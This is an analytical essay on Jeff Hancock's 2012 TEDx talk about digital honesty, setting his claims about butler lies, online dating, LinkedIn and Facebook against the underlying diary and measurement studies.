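# Jeff Hancock's TED talk "The Future of Lying" and its claims about digital honesty

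## What the 2012 talk argued and how it was received

"The Future of Lying" is a talk on deception and technology that the psychologist Jeff Hancock gave in September 2012 at TEDxWinnipeg, a local offshoot of the TED conferences. Its main claim is that people are often more honest in mediated communication (through a technology such as telephone, email or text message) than they are face to face. Many people expect more lying online, because someone typing at a screen can't be seen and can claim to be almost anyone. Hancock told the audience that he had expected this too, but that the research had contradicted it.

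Lee (2018) recounts in *Interview with Jeff Hancock* that Hancock worked as a customs officer in Canada before he earned a doctorate in psychology at Dalhousie University. At the time of the talk, he taught at Cornell University. He is now a professor of communication at Stanford and the founding director of its Social Media Lab, according to the Brown Institute's *Jeff Hancock*.

### From butler lies to the written record

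Hancock began *The future of lying* by saying that research shows we all lie once or twice a day. He asked who in the room had lied in the past 24 hours and judged that about two thirds had raised a hand. The other third, he said, hadn't lied, or had perhaps forgotten, or were lying to him about their lying. One or two lies a day is an average, as the introduction to *The truth about lying*, a TED playlist that includes the talk, makes clear. Many people could therefore have told no lies that day, so an honest third would fit the research, though not Hancock's words "we all".

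Hancock next described three kinds of lie that he called new. One is the butler lie, a small lie that starts, ends or avoids a conversation. His examples were "on my way" from someone who has not left yet, a false claim that a phone's battery had died, and "got work, gotta go" from someone who is just bored. The name refers to the butlers who once screened a household's callers. These lies work because the person on the other end of the phone does not know where you are, what you are doing or who is with you. Hancock said that people who tell butler lies want to skip a conversation but keep the relationship, and are not "just people being jerks".

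A sock puppet is a false online identity that someone uses to praise or defend themselves. Hancock had a fresh case, the British crime writer R.J. Ellory, who had reviewed his own novel on Amazon as "Nicodemus Jones" and promised that it would touch the reader's soul. (Ellory used at least two pseudonyms and also ran down his competitors' books, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yet more literary furor over fake book reviews*. Hancock left that nastier half of the story out.)

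The "Chinese Water Army" uses the same trick on a large scale. It consists of thousands of people in China who take small payments to write reviews or propaganda for companies and the government. North Americans call this astroturfing, meaning coordinated fake opinion made to look spontaneous.

Little about these kinds of lies is new except the scale of the Water Army and perhaps the particular excuses in butler lies. Hancock himself pointed out that Walt Whitman reviewed his own work long before the internet, so the sock puppet is old, though many more people can now do it together. People surely also made excuses to get out of conversations before they had phones.

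After spending several minutes on three kinds of lie, Hancock unexpectedly defended the internet. He first narrowed the question to communication with friends, family, coworkers and loved ones, "the conversations that really matter". He set aside anonymous sex chatrooms, where he assured the audience there is deception, and the Nigerian prince who emails about getting 43 million out of the country. This narrowing also excludes the sock puppet and the Water Army, whose victims are mostly strangers, so the butler lie is the only one of the three that remains.

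Hancock described several studies briefly. People who kept a diary of their conversations and lies for a week lied least in email and most on the phone. Job applicants were more honest about their skills and responsibilities on LinkedIn than in paper resumes. Strangers who saw only a Facebook profile judged its owner's personality much as four good friends did. Online daters often lied about their height, weight or age, but only slightly.

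Hancock offered a two-part explanation for these findings. The first part is mostly about why the intuition fails. On average, people can tell whether a statement is a lie 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and half a century of research has found no reliable outward sign of lying. Most people say they watch the eyes, but the eyes are not a reliable clue. Hiding behind a keyboard therefore gains a liar very little, because people are poor at catching lies face to face anyway. Hancock added that people lie for a reason, to protect themselves or to get something for themselves or someone else, and that being out of sight does not give them one.

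Hancock then turned to the origins of language to make what he called the more fundamental point. Humans began to speak between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, and about 100 billion people have lived since. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and the printing press about 500, and literacy stayed low until the Second World War. So for nearly everyone who ever lived, spoken words left no record. People evolved to talk under those conditions, but now they write things down all day. Hancock expected that everything people do, not just what they write, would soon leave a record.

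A lie in an email leaves copies on the liar's computer and the recipient's, and a researcher may also examine it with a program that looks for the language of deception. Hancock showed the audience one such lie, a fake hotel review that his team had paid someone to write. He closed by warning that lying online "can be very dangerous" and suggesting that people ask, before saying or doing something, whether they want it in their personal record.

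### A finding, an explanation and a piece of advice

The 18-minute talk combines three separate claims. Hancock reports that mediated communication is often more honest than face-to-face talk, suggests that records have something to do with it, and advises people to think about the record they leave. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

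Of the four kinds of study that Hancock described, only the diaries could compare a technology with talking in person. The LinkedIn study compared one kind of written resume with another. The Facebook and dating studies checked profiles against friends' judgments, a tape measure or a driver's license, but nobody measured what the same daters would have said about their height in person. In a commentary for CNN a few months later, *Facebook is like truth serum* (Hancock, 2013), Hancock wrote that online dating "isn't really that different from meeting someone in a bar". That may well be right, but a claim of no difference can't also be evidence that people are more honest online.

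Hancock's own evidence also contradicts the claim that "technology makes people more honest", because the telephone is a technology and was the medium with the most lies. "Email makes people more honest" is closer to what he found. The Stanford Social Media Lab's *Truth, trust, and technology* now says more mildly that the lab's research suggests lies "are not more prevalent online than offline". That claim is much weaker than "more honest than face to face" and easier to defend.

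Hancock's explanation of why people are more honest online leaves out a step, which is easy to miss while listening. He began with the first humans to use language, moved to the present, and then described how wonderful today's records of communication are for social scientists. He never quite said that people lie less because they know their words will last, so listeners supply that link themselves.

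Hancock's evolutionary story seems to undercut the claim that lasting records keep people honest online. In the CNN commentary, he wrote that because speech disappeared without a record for tens of thousands of years, people are "not wired to automatically remember" that their emails, texts and Facebook chats leave a semi-permanent one. As proof he offered any politician caught in a recent scandal. But a record that people forget about can't stop them from lying; it can only expose them afterwards. Perhaps people learn from a few embarrassing episodes to be careful in email, whatever their instincts. That sounds plausible, but then the evolutionary history adds nothing to the explanation of their honesty.

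Butler lies are also a problem for the explanation. A false "on my way" text stays on two phones indefinitely, but people still send it because nothing in the message shows where they were. Permanence alone does not seem to deter anyone. It might deter people when someone who sees the claim can check it or already knows the truth, as with a job title on LinkedIn or a dater's height once the two people meet. Hancock said that a dater who turns up looking completely different from the profile has lost the date. That is a good explanation of why daters lie only a little, but it does not depend on archives.

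In the commentary Hancock also gave a reason that was missing from the talk, which is that people think of themselves as honest and lying violates that picture. The feeling is strongest, he wrote, with people they have a relationship with or want one with, "like future employers and dates". This quietly repairs another loose joint. On stage he had restricted himself to friends, family and coworkers, and then used studies of people presenting themselves to employers and possible partners. (The commentary also has a trillion humans living since speech began, where the talk has 100 billion. The smaller number is the one near demographers' estimates. Nothing in the argument turns on it.)

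The advice to think before sending does not depend on these claims. Even if people lied twice as often by email as in person, each lie would still leave a copy with someone else, so the advice would still be sensible. It makes most sense if the explanation is weak, because people who already keep the record in mind don't need to be reminded of it.

### Reception

TED's staff turned the advice into a stronger claim. According to the TED summary, as it appears in TheTVDB's *The future of lying* (2016), the searchability and permanence of information online "may even keep us honest". Hancock had ended by warning liars, but he had not claimed that the warning worked. The summary also states that he does not believe "that the anonymity of the internet encourages dishonesty". In the talk, he said that being out of sight does not make people lie, and he explicitly set anonymity aside.

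Later coverage repeated the bolder version of the talk's claim. NPR included the talk in "Why We Lie", a June 2014 episode of the TED Radio Hour, and NPR's *Does Technology Make Us More Honest?* says that some technology "might actually force us to be more honest". The biography on the same page goes further, crediting the "permanent record of verifiable facts" with keeping people honest. Unfortunately, the shorter summaries leave out the useful word "verifiable". In January 2016, Radio New Zealand listed an episode also called "Why We Lie", with five TED speakers on deception, according to RNZ's *Jeff Hancock*.

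The talk's audience grew steadily. A 2014 conference biography, Sched's *Jeff Hancock*, lists more than 800,000 views, and Lee gives over a million in 2018. An undated copy of TED's page for Hancock's *The future of lying* shows 1,347,124. His speakers' bureau, Stern Strategy Group, gives the highest figure, more than 1.5 million.

Teachers took the talk up early. TED-Ed, TED's education channel, posted it on YouTube on April 3, 2013, according to Glasp's *The future of lying*. TED has also used the title "3 types of (digital) lies" for it there, as Class Central's *3 Types of Digital Lies* shows. That title refers to the butler lie and the other two types but leaves out the claim about honesty. Oxford University Press offers the talk to instructors as a supplement to a communication textbook and describes it in one line, saying that Hancock "proposes that most of us lie in small ways every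 day". Hancock made that point only as an introduction, so a student who read only that line would think the talk was about how much people lie.

Some of the early reaction was to Hancock's research in general. In February 2013 the futurist Brian David Johnson published an essay in Slate, *The Future of Lying*, which shares the talk's title but never mentions the talk. Johnson had read about Hancock's work on programs that detect lies in text, and the prospect scared him. He thought of Orwell's Ministry of Truth and asked who would define the truth that such a program enforced. He also thought a world without white lies would be less human, because small untruths ("Oh, I'm sorry", to someone you have bumped into) keep people from fighting. He hoped for software that would catch harmful deception and let kind lies through.

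Hancock had partly answered this on stage. He said his program was for fake hotel reviews, not for finding out whether your girlfriend is lying in a text message, because different kinds of lies have different patterns of language. But he then said that researchers can now study all of those kinds because everything is on record. So Johnson's worry still applies to later programs. It also applies to the butler lie, a clear example of a white lie, which a shared location would expose at once.

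The most direct objection came from Lauren Liebe, who reviewed the talk in *The Future of Lying* (Liebe, 2013), written for a digital humanities seminar at the University of Alabama in April 2013. She was willing to believe that people in general lie less online, but not to conclude that the internet makes lying no easier. She argued that Facebook and email may encourage honesty, because Facebook ties words to a person and email resembles ordinary conversation, but she doubted that this carries over to places where people can stay anonymous. A quick search gave her several million hits on scams, including fake appeals for victims of the Boston Marathon bombing nine days earlier. In the comments, another student, Alex Pieschel, suggested that Hancock needed separate words for "scamming" and "lying", and called anonymity "an important missing piece".

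Several million search hits don't measure how often people lie per message, and Hancock had told the audience he was leaving out scams, so this objection does little to refute the talk. It is an entirely fair criticism, though, of the title, "The Future of Lying," and of the summary about the anonymity of the internet. Both suggest that the talk covers the whole internet, but its findings concern messages between people who know each other, such as email to a sister. Liebe also shows how naturally listeners supply the missing step in Hancock's explanation. In her retelling, people "have come to realize" that their words can be made permanent and have grown more truthful as a result, which is a neater explanation than Hancock gave.

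Six years after the talk, Hancock told Stanford's alumni magazine that each person has at least two online worlds (*The Truth About Online Lying*, Stanford Magazine, 2018). The "inside world" is the people you know, such as family, friends and colleagues. The "outside world" is everything that reaches you from sources you don't know, such as tweets, news articles and comments. People tend to be more honest online in the inside world, partly because messages leave a record and partly because they will deal with each other again and don't want to be known as liars. Liars in the outside world have little or no reputation to lose, and Hancock placed sock puppets, purchased likes, propaganda bots and fake news in this category. He said that how far you can trust a message online depends on how well you know its source.

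This concedes most of what Liebe wanted and also changes what records are supposed to do. A fake review is as permanent as an email to a colleague, but the writer doesn't care because nobody can trace it to them. Strangers can trust each other under the right conditions, and Hancock gave Airbnb and Uber as examples. Their ratings are public and hard to rig, and the company backs the transaction. If an Uber driver cheats a passenger, there is a log of the route and someone to complain to.

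In the same interview, Hancock told Stanford Magazine he was most surprised in his research by how much better psychology predicts deception than anything about the technology does. Using a phone or a computer does not in itself make a person more or less likely to lie. He mentioned recent work on the first conversations between online daters, in which the medium was the same but their lies varied with their motives. They lied to seem attractive to people they wanted to meet ("I love puppies too!") and lied about being busy to people they didn't.

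That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the 2012 talk's argument. If motives are the main predictor of lying, email may look honest because of what people use it for and whom they write to, and the record it leaves may matter only slightly. Hancock did not withdraw the older claim, however. He said in 2018 that when people review their personal communications, they still find their online messages more honest than their phone calls or in-person conversations, though this evidence relies on people's own reports of their lies.

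## People's reports of their own lies

Most of the evidence that people lie less by email than in person comes from diaries. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults record their conversations and their lies. The students told about two lies a day and the others about one, which is the source of the talk's "once or twice a day". Both groups lied in a larger share of phone calls than of face-to-face conversations. Email was still rare at the time, and the participants wrote too few letters to compare.

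### The 2004 diary study

In *Deception and Design* (2004), Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie repeated the exercise with email and instant messaging added. They recruited 30 students from communication courses and excluded two who hadn't followed the instructions. The other 28 filled in forms at least once a day for seven days. A lie was any intentional attempt to mislead someone, however small, except answering "fine" to "How are you?" The students recorded 1,198 interactions and 310 lies, or about 1.6 lies per student per day. The researchers calculated a lie rate for each medium by dividing the number of lies told in it by the number of interactions in it.

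They were testing three theories. Media richness theory, which comes from research on managers, holds that people choose "rich" media, with many cues and instant feedback, for ambiguous tasks. Lying is an ambiguous task, so people should lie most in person. DePaulo's group had proposed the social distance hypothesis, which predicts the opposite. Because lying is uncomfortable, people should do it from as far away as they can, which means by email.

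Hancock's group thought both theories were too simple, because each ranks media along a single scale. Their feature-based model predicts lying from three features of a medium. Synchronous media, where people talk in real time, should produce more lies because most lies are unplanned. If a friend asks what you think of his new shirt, you have to answer right away. Recordability should reduce lying, because liars don't want to leave proof. Distance should increase it, because you can't claim to be working in front of someone who can see that you aren't.

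In the table, 1 marks the medium where a theory predicts the most lying.

| Medium | Feature-based model | Media richness theory | Social distance hypothesis | Reported lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 37% |
| Face to face | 2 (tied) | 1 | 4 | 27% |
| Instant messaging | 2 (tied) | 3 | 2 | 21% |
| Email | 3 | 4 | 1 | 14% |

The feature-based model fits best, since the difference in lying between instant messaging and face-to-face conversation was not statistically significant. The social distance hypothesis is badly wrong about email. Media richness theory fits better than its reputation in this literature suggests, because its only wrong prediction is that people lie less on the phone than face to face.

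### Nine email lies

The email result, which the talk depends on, rests on nine lies. Nine students told one each. (Nine people rated how planned and how important their email lies were, so nobody can have told two.)

It is harder to say how many emails those nine lies came from, because the published table contains a mistake. It lists 97 instant-messaging interactions and 155 emails, but its daily averages of 0.79 and 0.49 per person, multiplied by 28 people and 7 days, give about 155 instant-messaging interactions and 96 emails. Someone evidently swapped the two totals. They could have swapped the averages instead, but that fits the reported lie rates less well. The students told 27 lies by instant message, which is 17 percent of 155 interactions or 28 percent of 97, and the reported rate is 21 percent.

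Nine lies in 97 emails is 9 percent, but the reported rate is 14 percent. This may not be another mistake. Hancock and Gonzales explain in *Deception in computer-mediated communication* that the team calculated a rate for each person. Averaging those rates can give a different answer from pooling all the emails. Suppose one student sends 20 emails with one lie (5 percent) and another sends two emails with one lie (50 percent). Their average rate is 27.5 percent, though only 2 of the 22 emails, or 9 percent, contain a lie.

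Averaging by person keeps heavy emailers from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to people who logged hardly any email. The test comparing email with face-to-face conversation had 21 degrees of freedom, so it covered only 22 people. For the average lying rate to reach 14 percent when nine of them told one lie each, those nine must typically have logged about three emails each. The difference was statistically significant, but two or three more lies from people who logged so few emails could have erased it.

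The rule for counting interactions was also skewed toward lies. As in DePaulo's study, students recorded a conversation only if it lasted at least ten minutes, and an email only if it took at least ten minutes to write. The researchers waived the minimum whenever there was a lie, so a quick email counted only if it was dishonest. George (2006), in *Researching life in e-society with diary studies*, used the same rule in a replication and concluded that it overstates lying and undercounts email. This probably doesn't hurt Hancock's conclusion, because few emails take ten minutes to write. Email may well have lost more honest exchanges than the phone did, and its true lying rate would then be even lower.

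Counting lies per phone call or email can make people look more honest by email, even if they lie equally often per sentence in both. A ten-minute phone call contains dozens of turns, any of which could be a lie, whereas an email is a single turn. Using a different unit can reverse the ranking. Mattitiyahu Zimbler of the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared lies with the total number of words and found the most lying in email, as the health site EmpowHER reported.

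Even if people lie least by email, the diary study can't establish that they do so because email leaves a record. Email is also slower than the phone, so someone who gets the question about the shirt by email has an hour to think of an answer that is both kind and true. A better comparison is between the phone and instant messaging, which in the model differ only in whether they leave a record. The lying rates were 37 percent by phone and 21 percent by instant message, consistent with Hancock's explanation. But Hancock and colleagues reported tests of each medium only against face-to-face conversation, so it is unclear whether chance could explain this gap. Instant messages are also typed, and slower than speech. A clean test would use one app and the same pairs of friends, and vary only whether the app keeps or deletes their messages.

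Another 2004 result seems to point the other way. Students who used email more often told more email lies (a correlation of .43), and the researchers wondered whether people would lie more in text as they got used to it. But this correlation uses the number of lies, not the lie rate, and people who send more email have more chances to lie in it. Nobody told more than one email lie, so the correlation effectively compares the nine people who told one with those who told none.

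### Later diaries

Hancock's team ran a follow-up diary study and again found the most lies on the phone and the fewest in email, according to Hancock and Gonzales. Students also told most of their lies to strangers and acquaintances in person, but most of their lies to people close to them through technology. That is awkward for a talk about friends and family, though it may only reflect how students keep in touch with family in another city, since these are counts of lies and not rates.

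*Not All Lies Are Spontaneous* (Whitty, Buchanan and colleagues, 2011) is based on complete diaries from 76 British students, who each reported about 150 interactions in a week, compared with 43 in the 2004 study. Many must have been brief, because more than a third were text messages. Including so many more honest exchanges lowered the lie rates to 13 percent on the phone, 8 percent face to face, 4 percent in instant messages, 3 percent in email and 2 percent in texts.

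This finding supports the idea that people lie less in writing, though again there were only about eight email lies. It fits the feature-based model less well, because the rate of lying was much lower in instant messaging than in face-to-face conversation, and the model predicts that the two should be the same. Whitty and colleagues suggested that instant messaging is not quite synchronous, and that a short pause before replying may be enough for people to choose honesty. If so, the pause explains at least some of the honesty that the talk's listeners would attribute to messages being recorded.

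George's replication with Al Robb did not find writing more honest than speech. Their 25 students used handheld computers to log 413 interactions, 104 of which contained lies. George's published percentages work out to lie rates of about 33 percent on the phone, 26 percent in email and instant messages combined, and 21 percent face to face. Only ten of the lies were in writing, so this evidence against Hancock is weak, but it is about as strong as the nine email lies in his favor. In a second study with a five-minute minimum, 24 students logged 695 interactions. George and Robb published both studies in 2008 as *Deception and computer-mediated communication in daily life*. They put lying at 22 to 25 percent of interactions and concluded that the differences between media seemed to be shrinking.

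The largest of these diary studies is by David Markowitz, a former student of Hancock's. Markowitz (2021), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Deception and Design*, had 250 people record their interactions and lies for seven days across six media. Becker's Hospital Review's *People most likely to lie on video chat than in person* gives the results as 12.3 percent for video chat, 11.8 for the phone, 9.6 in person, 8.6 on social media, 8.2 in texts and 7.8 in email. (The article calls these shares of all lies, but they add up to only 58 percent. They are lie rates.)

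The replication ranked the media in the same order Hancock found in 2004, and with nine times as many people, it is much better evidence for that order than the original study. But the gap between email and face-to-face conversation was much smaller in 2021, at less than two percentage points, compared with 13 in 2004. Markowitz described the effects of the medium as small and found that differences between people explained more of the variation in lying.

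In 2004 Hancock and colleagues used their model to advise designers that videoconferencing should reduce deception, because it shows where people are and what they are doing. But in Markowitz's study, video chat had the highest rate of deception of any medium. Markowitz classed it with the phone as synchronous, distant and unrecorded, and under that classification the result fits the model. Since the same model had also supported the opposite advice, it seems flexible enough to fit either result.

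These people also chose which medium to use. In The Conversation's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, Markowitz pointed out that people might email only their colleagues and save video chat for closer relationships. Lie rates would then differ between media even if the technology had no effect, much as Hancock's later remark about motives would suggest.

### How often people lie

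For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, which fits the talk's opening claim that "we all lie" once or twice a day. But 59.9 percent of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3 percent of respondents told half of all the lies, including one person who reported 53.

The typical person doesn't lie on a typical day, but "we all lie" is much closer to the truth over a week. In DePaulo's student sample, 76 of 77 people told at least one lie, as did 47 of the 49 participants in George and Robb's two studies.

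Serota and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern, though milder, when they reanalyzed DePaulo's student diaries and both of George and Robb's studies. (They couldn't get the 2004 data.) It held for both face-to-face and mediated lies. Hancock has since found it too, in a study of text messages with Reynolds and colleagues, which reported that most participants lied infrequently while a few told a great many lies. Part of the explanation may be skill or confidence. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, a survey of 194 people by Verigin, Meijer and colleagues, found that people who rated themselves better liars also reported telling more lies a day. But someone who enjoys being thought a skilled liar might exaggerate both their ability and how often they lie.

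All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and Levine (2014) cite work by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, who found that self-reported lying correlates with other measures of lying. This suggests that people who report many lies do lie more, but it doesn't settle whether they report their email lies as fully as their spoken ones.

Underreporting could easily differ by medium, although Hancock and colleagues argued that it shouldn't affect the comparison because the same people kept records for every medium. People probably forget a spoken fib sooner than a written one, which would make speech look more honest than it is. On the other hand, the students rated their email lies as much more planned than their face-to-face ones (6.3 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale), and a planned lie may be harder to admit to. There is no good way to tell from the diaries which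 bias is larger.

Diaries are at least better than asking people for their impressions. When Hancock's team asked diarists where they had lied most, many named email, though their own diaries recorded the fewest lies there. Hypothetical questions also produce inconsistent answers. Hancock and Gonzales describe one study in which people said they would lie more by email than in person, and another in which managers preferred to deliver a lie face to face.

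### The lies people leave in writing

In other studies, people judged their actual messages, so they didn't have to remember what they had said. In *Butler Lies* (Hancock, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2009), 50 instant messaging users rated each message for deception as they sent it. They rated about a tenth of their messages as lies, and about a fifth of those were butler lies.

In *Butler Lies From Both Sides* (2013), Reynolds, Smith and colleagues brought 82 pairs of students, nearly all of them friends, into a laboratory. Each student copied out up to 15 of the latest texts they had sent to their partner and marked the deceptive ones. Of the 2,341 texts, 219 (9.4 percent) were lies. This rate isn't comparable to the 27 percent for face-to-face conversations in 2004, because a single conversation contains many messages. Among texts about starting, ending or arranging contact, 21.7 percent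 were deceptive, compared with 6.2 percent of all other texts. Lies about contact, known as butler lies, made up nearly half of the total.

The students told these lies even though both phones kept a copy of the messages, which fits the idea that a record deters people only from lies the recipient can check.

In Hancock's follow-up diary study, the most common email lie was an excuse to a professor, such as claiming that a paper was unfinished because the printer had died. Hancock and Gonzales think email gives people time to build an explanation that will survive later scrutiny. If so, the record that email leaves may change which lies people tell as well as how many.

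The dating-app study that Hancock mentioned in 2018 also fits the pattern. Markowitz and Hancock asked about 200 people to rate some 3,000 messages they had sent to matches before meeting them. Stanford News (2018) described the lies as polite ways to hide not wanting to interact. For a heading in Time, Markowitz chose the example "My phone died at the gym", an excuse that a match cannot check.

Even with the message in front of them, researchers depend on the sender to say whether it was a lie. The sender's friends are not much help. In the texting study, Reynolds and colleagues showed each student a friend's messages and asked which were deceptive. The students expected some butler lies, though fewer than their friends had told, and were not very accurate at identifying them.

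## Dating profiles, resumes and Facebook pages compared with the truth

In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) measured the heights of 40 men and 40 women who used dating sites, so they didn't have to ask whether the daters had lied about them. The study is in one respect the strongest evidence in the talk, because it doesn't rely on people to admit lying.

### Measuring online daters

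The team advertised in New York for daters to take part in a study of "self-presentation", without mentioning lies. They invited 251 of the 479 people who signed up, and 84 made an appointment, though four of these turned out not to meet the study's criteria. Participants rated the accuracy of each item on a printout of their own profile. Then a researcher measured their height without shoes, weighed them and copied their age from their driver's license.

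A height counted as a lie if it was off by more than half an inch, a weight if it was off by more than five pounds, and an age if it was wrong at all. By these rules, 81 percent of the daters lied about at least one of these. About 60 percent lied about their weight, 48 percent about their height and 19 percent about their age. The average error, in either direction, was 0.77 inches, 9 pounds and about half a year. Women understated their weight by 8.5 pounds on average and men by 2 pounds.

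Toma and colleagues gave two reasons to think the daters' errors were deliberate. Most of the errors were flattering, whereas honest mistakes should go in both directions, and people whose profiles were further from the truth also rated them as less accurate. The ratings are convincing evidence for age (a correlation of −.73) but much less so for weight (−.30) and height (−.22). Self-deception could also produce flattering errors, since people who fool themselves about their weight presumably underestimate it.

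In his talk, Hancock overstated how much the men lied about their height. He said that "all the guys were lying about their height", by about nine tenths of an inch. In the paper, 55 percent of the men did, and men overstated their height by 0.57 inches on average. The nine tenths figure may be the men's average error in either direction, which the paper doesn't report separately, or it may come from his joke about a man who is 5'8" and one tenth and rounds up to 5'9".

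Hancock was wrong to say that daters "always lied by a little bit". "Usually" would have been accurate, because the biggest lies in Toma and colleagues' paper were 3 inches of height, 35 pounds of weight and 11 years of age. (The paper's results section puts the largest age lie at nine years. *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, the 2007 conference version by Hancock, Toma and Ellison, has the same mismatch.) Toma and colleagues suggested that people remember and retell the few extreme lies, which may be how online dating got its reputation. They also noted that extreme liars may have been less willing to come to the lab.

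### Why the lies were small

Hancock said the lies in dating profiles were small because the daters expected to meet for coffee, where the other person would see the truth. Later in the talk he discussed a different constraint, the lasting record, which lets someone check a claim afterwards. A third constraint is an audience that already knows the truth and can spot a lie immediately. The three often occur together, but not always. A forum post under a false name leaves a record, but usually the writer doesn't expect to meet the readers, and the readers don't already know the truth. If you lie to your sister on the phone about your childhood, she knows the truth, but there is no record.

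The dating study can't show whether the written record or the prospect of meeting kept the lies small. Every profile was a record, and nearly everyone presumably hoped to meet someone, so there was no comparison group. The lies might have stayed small without either constraint. Toma and colleagues cite work by Mazar and Ariely, who found that people cheat only a little even when nobody can catch them, apparently because they want to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

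The coffee date also doesn't explain which facts people lied about. In person, an inch or two of height is easier to notice than a year or two of age, yet the daters lied about height two and a half times as often. Toma and colleagues point out that people can adjust their height with heels but can't change their age. Their sample was also young, and young people have little reason to lie about their age.

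In their own accounts, the daters do give the meeting a large role. Ellison, Hancock and Toma (2011), in *Profile as promise*, interviewed 37 of the 80 daters and concluded that they treat a profile as a promise about the person who will turn up. They accepted an extra inch of height but not seven. One smoker called herself a non-smoker because she would "quit without him ever knowing" if she met the right man. The daters also expected everyone else to exaggerate somewhat. If readers subtract an inch from every man's height, a man of 5'9" who writes 5'10" may not deceive anybody.

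These interviews also show how a lasting record can make a profile less honest, since a statement that was true when written can become false while it stays online. One dater had gained a few pounds since last updating the profile in September and had not changed the listed weight. Another had quit smoking when he or she wrote the profile, but started again under stress and left the profile unchanged because he or she "kind of liked it as not smoking".

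Toma and colleagues asked daters how many people in their lives knew about their profile, and the average was about seven. Daters who reported more such people rated their photographs as more accurate (a correlation of .41), but nothing else in the profile showed the same pattern.

Setionago (2026), in *Psychopathic individuals more tolerant of online dating deception, study finds*, reports that most dating-app users strongly disapprove of lies about gender, appearance or age but are considerably more tolerant of lies about weight. This finding concerns attitudes rather than measured behavior, but it matches what the New York daters did. Another team collected real profiles to see how well they convey personality. Its lead author, Sarra Jiwa, says in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Who did you swipe on?* that people often wanted to come across both accurately and positively, but sometimes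 wanted to present a different self.

### The photographs

In the talk, Hancock raised the familiar complaint about "the woman that didn't look at all like her photo" and answered it with a chart of men's heights. He had published much more relevant evidence three years earlier. For *Putting Your Best Face Forward*, Hancock and Toma (2009) photographed 54 daters in the lab in the same pose as their profile picture. Fifty students then saw the two pictures side by side and rated how accurate the profile picture was.

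The students rated 17 of the 54 photographs, or 31.5 percent, below the midpoint of the scale. Those 17 showed 13 of the 27 women in the study and 4 of the 27 men. The median photograph was 17 months old for women and 6 months old for men, and one woman's was 20 years old. Trained coders judged that seven of the women's photographs and none of the men's had been digitally retouched or airbrushed. The daters rated their own photographs about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 from the students.

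Hancock and Toma concluded that these inaccuracies were relatively large, unlike the ones about height and weight. The comparison is a bit harsh, because most people look better on a first date than in a psychology lab. Hancock and Toma told the students to ignore makeup and clothes, but that is hard to do.

Even so, the result fits poorly with the coffee-date explanation, because a face is the first thing a date sees. Perhaps daters take more liberties with photographs because a flattering picture isn't a false statement. Toma and colleagues found nobody using a picture of someone else. Unlike a man of 5'9" who wrote "six feet," a woman with an old photograph can defend it by truthfully saying that it shows her.

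### The LinkedIn experiment

The resume study was an experiment, so it is better evidence about causes. In *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes* (2012), Guillory and Hancock gave 119 students half an hour to write a resume for a consulting job with a high salary and requirements that students would struggle to meet. They offered $100 for the resume that best fit the job. They randomly assigned 37 students to write a Word document, 41 to make a private LinkedIn profile that only the student and the researchers could see, and 41 to make a public one.

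Afterwards, the researchers revealed that the study was about lying, assured the students that lying on resumes is common, and asked them to mark anything that could create a false belief. One student had claimed that nine people worked for their company, when the real number was six. Unlike the study with the tape measure, this one depends on people admitting their deceptions. About nine in ten students admitted to at least one.

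| Average lies per resume | Word document | Private LinkedIn | Public LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Abilities | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Involvement in jobs and activities | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Interests | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| All lies | 2.81 | 2.76 | 3.02 |

Guillory and Hancock had predicted fewer lies in the public profiles, but the public group averaged 3.02 lies each and the other two groups together averaged 2.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. The kinds of lies did differ. Students with public profiles lied less about their responsibilities (0.39 against 0.64) and more about their interests (0.37 against 0.10).

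This makes sense, because a former boss knows what you did at work but not what you enjoy. In *Study Shows People Less Likely to Lie on Online Resumes* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2012), Guillory said it is difficult for anyone to say "I know you're not interested in traveling". She also said that the groups lied about equally often, which contradicts the article's headline. Hancock guessed that students who had already padded their work history stopped there because they didn't want to feel like liars, but said, "We don't know for sure".

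On stage he said the LinkedIn resumes were more honest about what matters to employers, "like your responsibilities or your skills". The paper doesn't support the claim about skills. The public group told slightly more lies about their abilities than the others did, though the difference was not significant, and abilities were the most common subject of lies in all three groups. He also didn't mention that the groups told equal numbers of lies overall, or that the public group lied more about their interests. A listener would reasonably conclude that people lie less on LinkedIn, but the experiment found that they lie about different things.

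Even the result for responsibilities is weak, since it reached significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The result for interests is statistically stronger, but the numbers are small, with about 15 lies from 41 students against about 8 from the other 78. Publicity does seem to have moved lies toward claims that nobody could check, though the evidence that lies about interests rose is better than the evidence that lies about responsibilities fell. Abilities don't fit this pattern neatly. The researchers classed them as verifiable, but a former colleague may well not know whether you can use Adobe Illustrator.

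This experiment tested the effect of an audience but not of a record, because students in all three groups produced a written document that the researchers kept. The private LinkedIn profiles looked much like the Word documents, and only the potential audience changed. That audience was also rather imaginary, since the students had never used LinkedIn and had just made their accounts. Someone with 300 former colleagues among their connections might be more careful.

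### Personality on Facebook

For Facebook, Hancock relied on other people's research. He called the personality judgments made by strangers and by four good friends "pretty much identical". In the study, *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization* (Back et al., 2010), research assistants rated 236 profiles on five personality traits. The researchers then correlated the average rating with a measure of the owner's actual personality. Identical judgments would give a correlation of 1.

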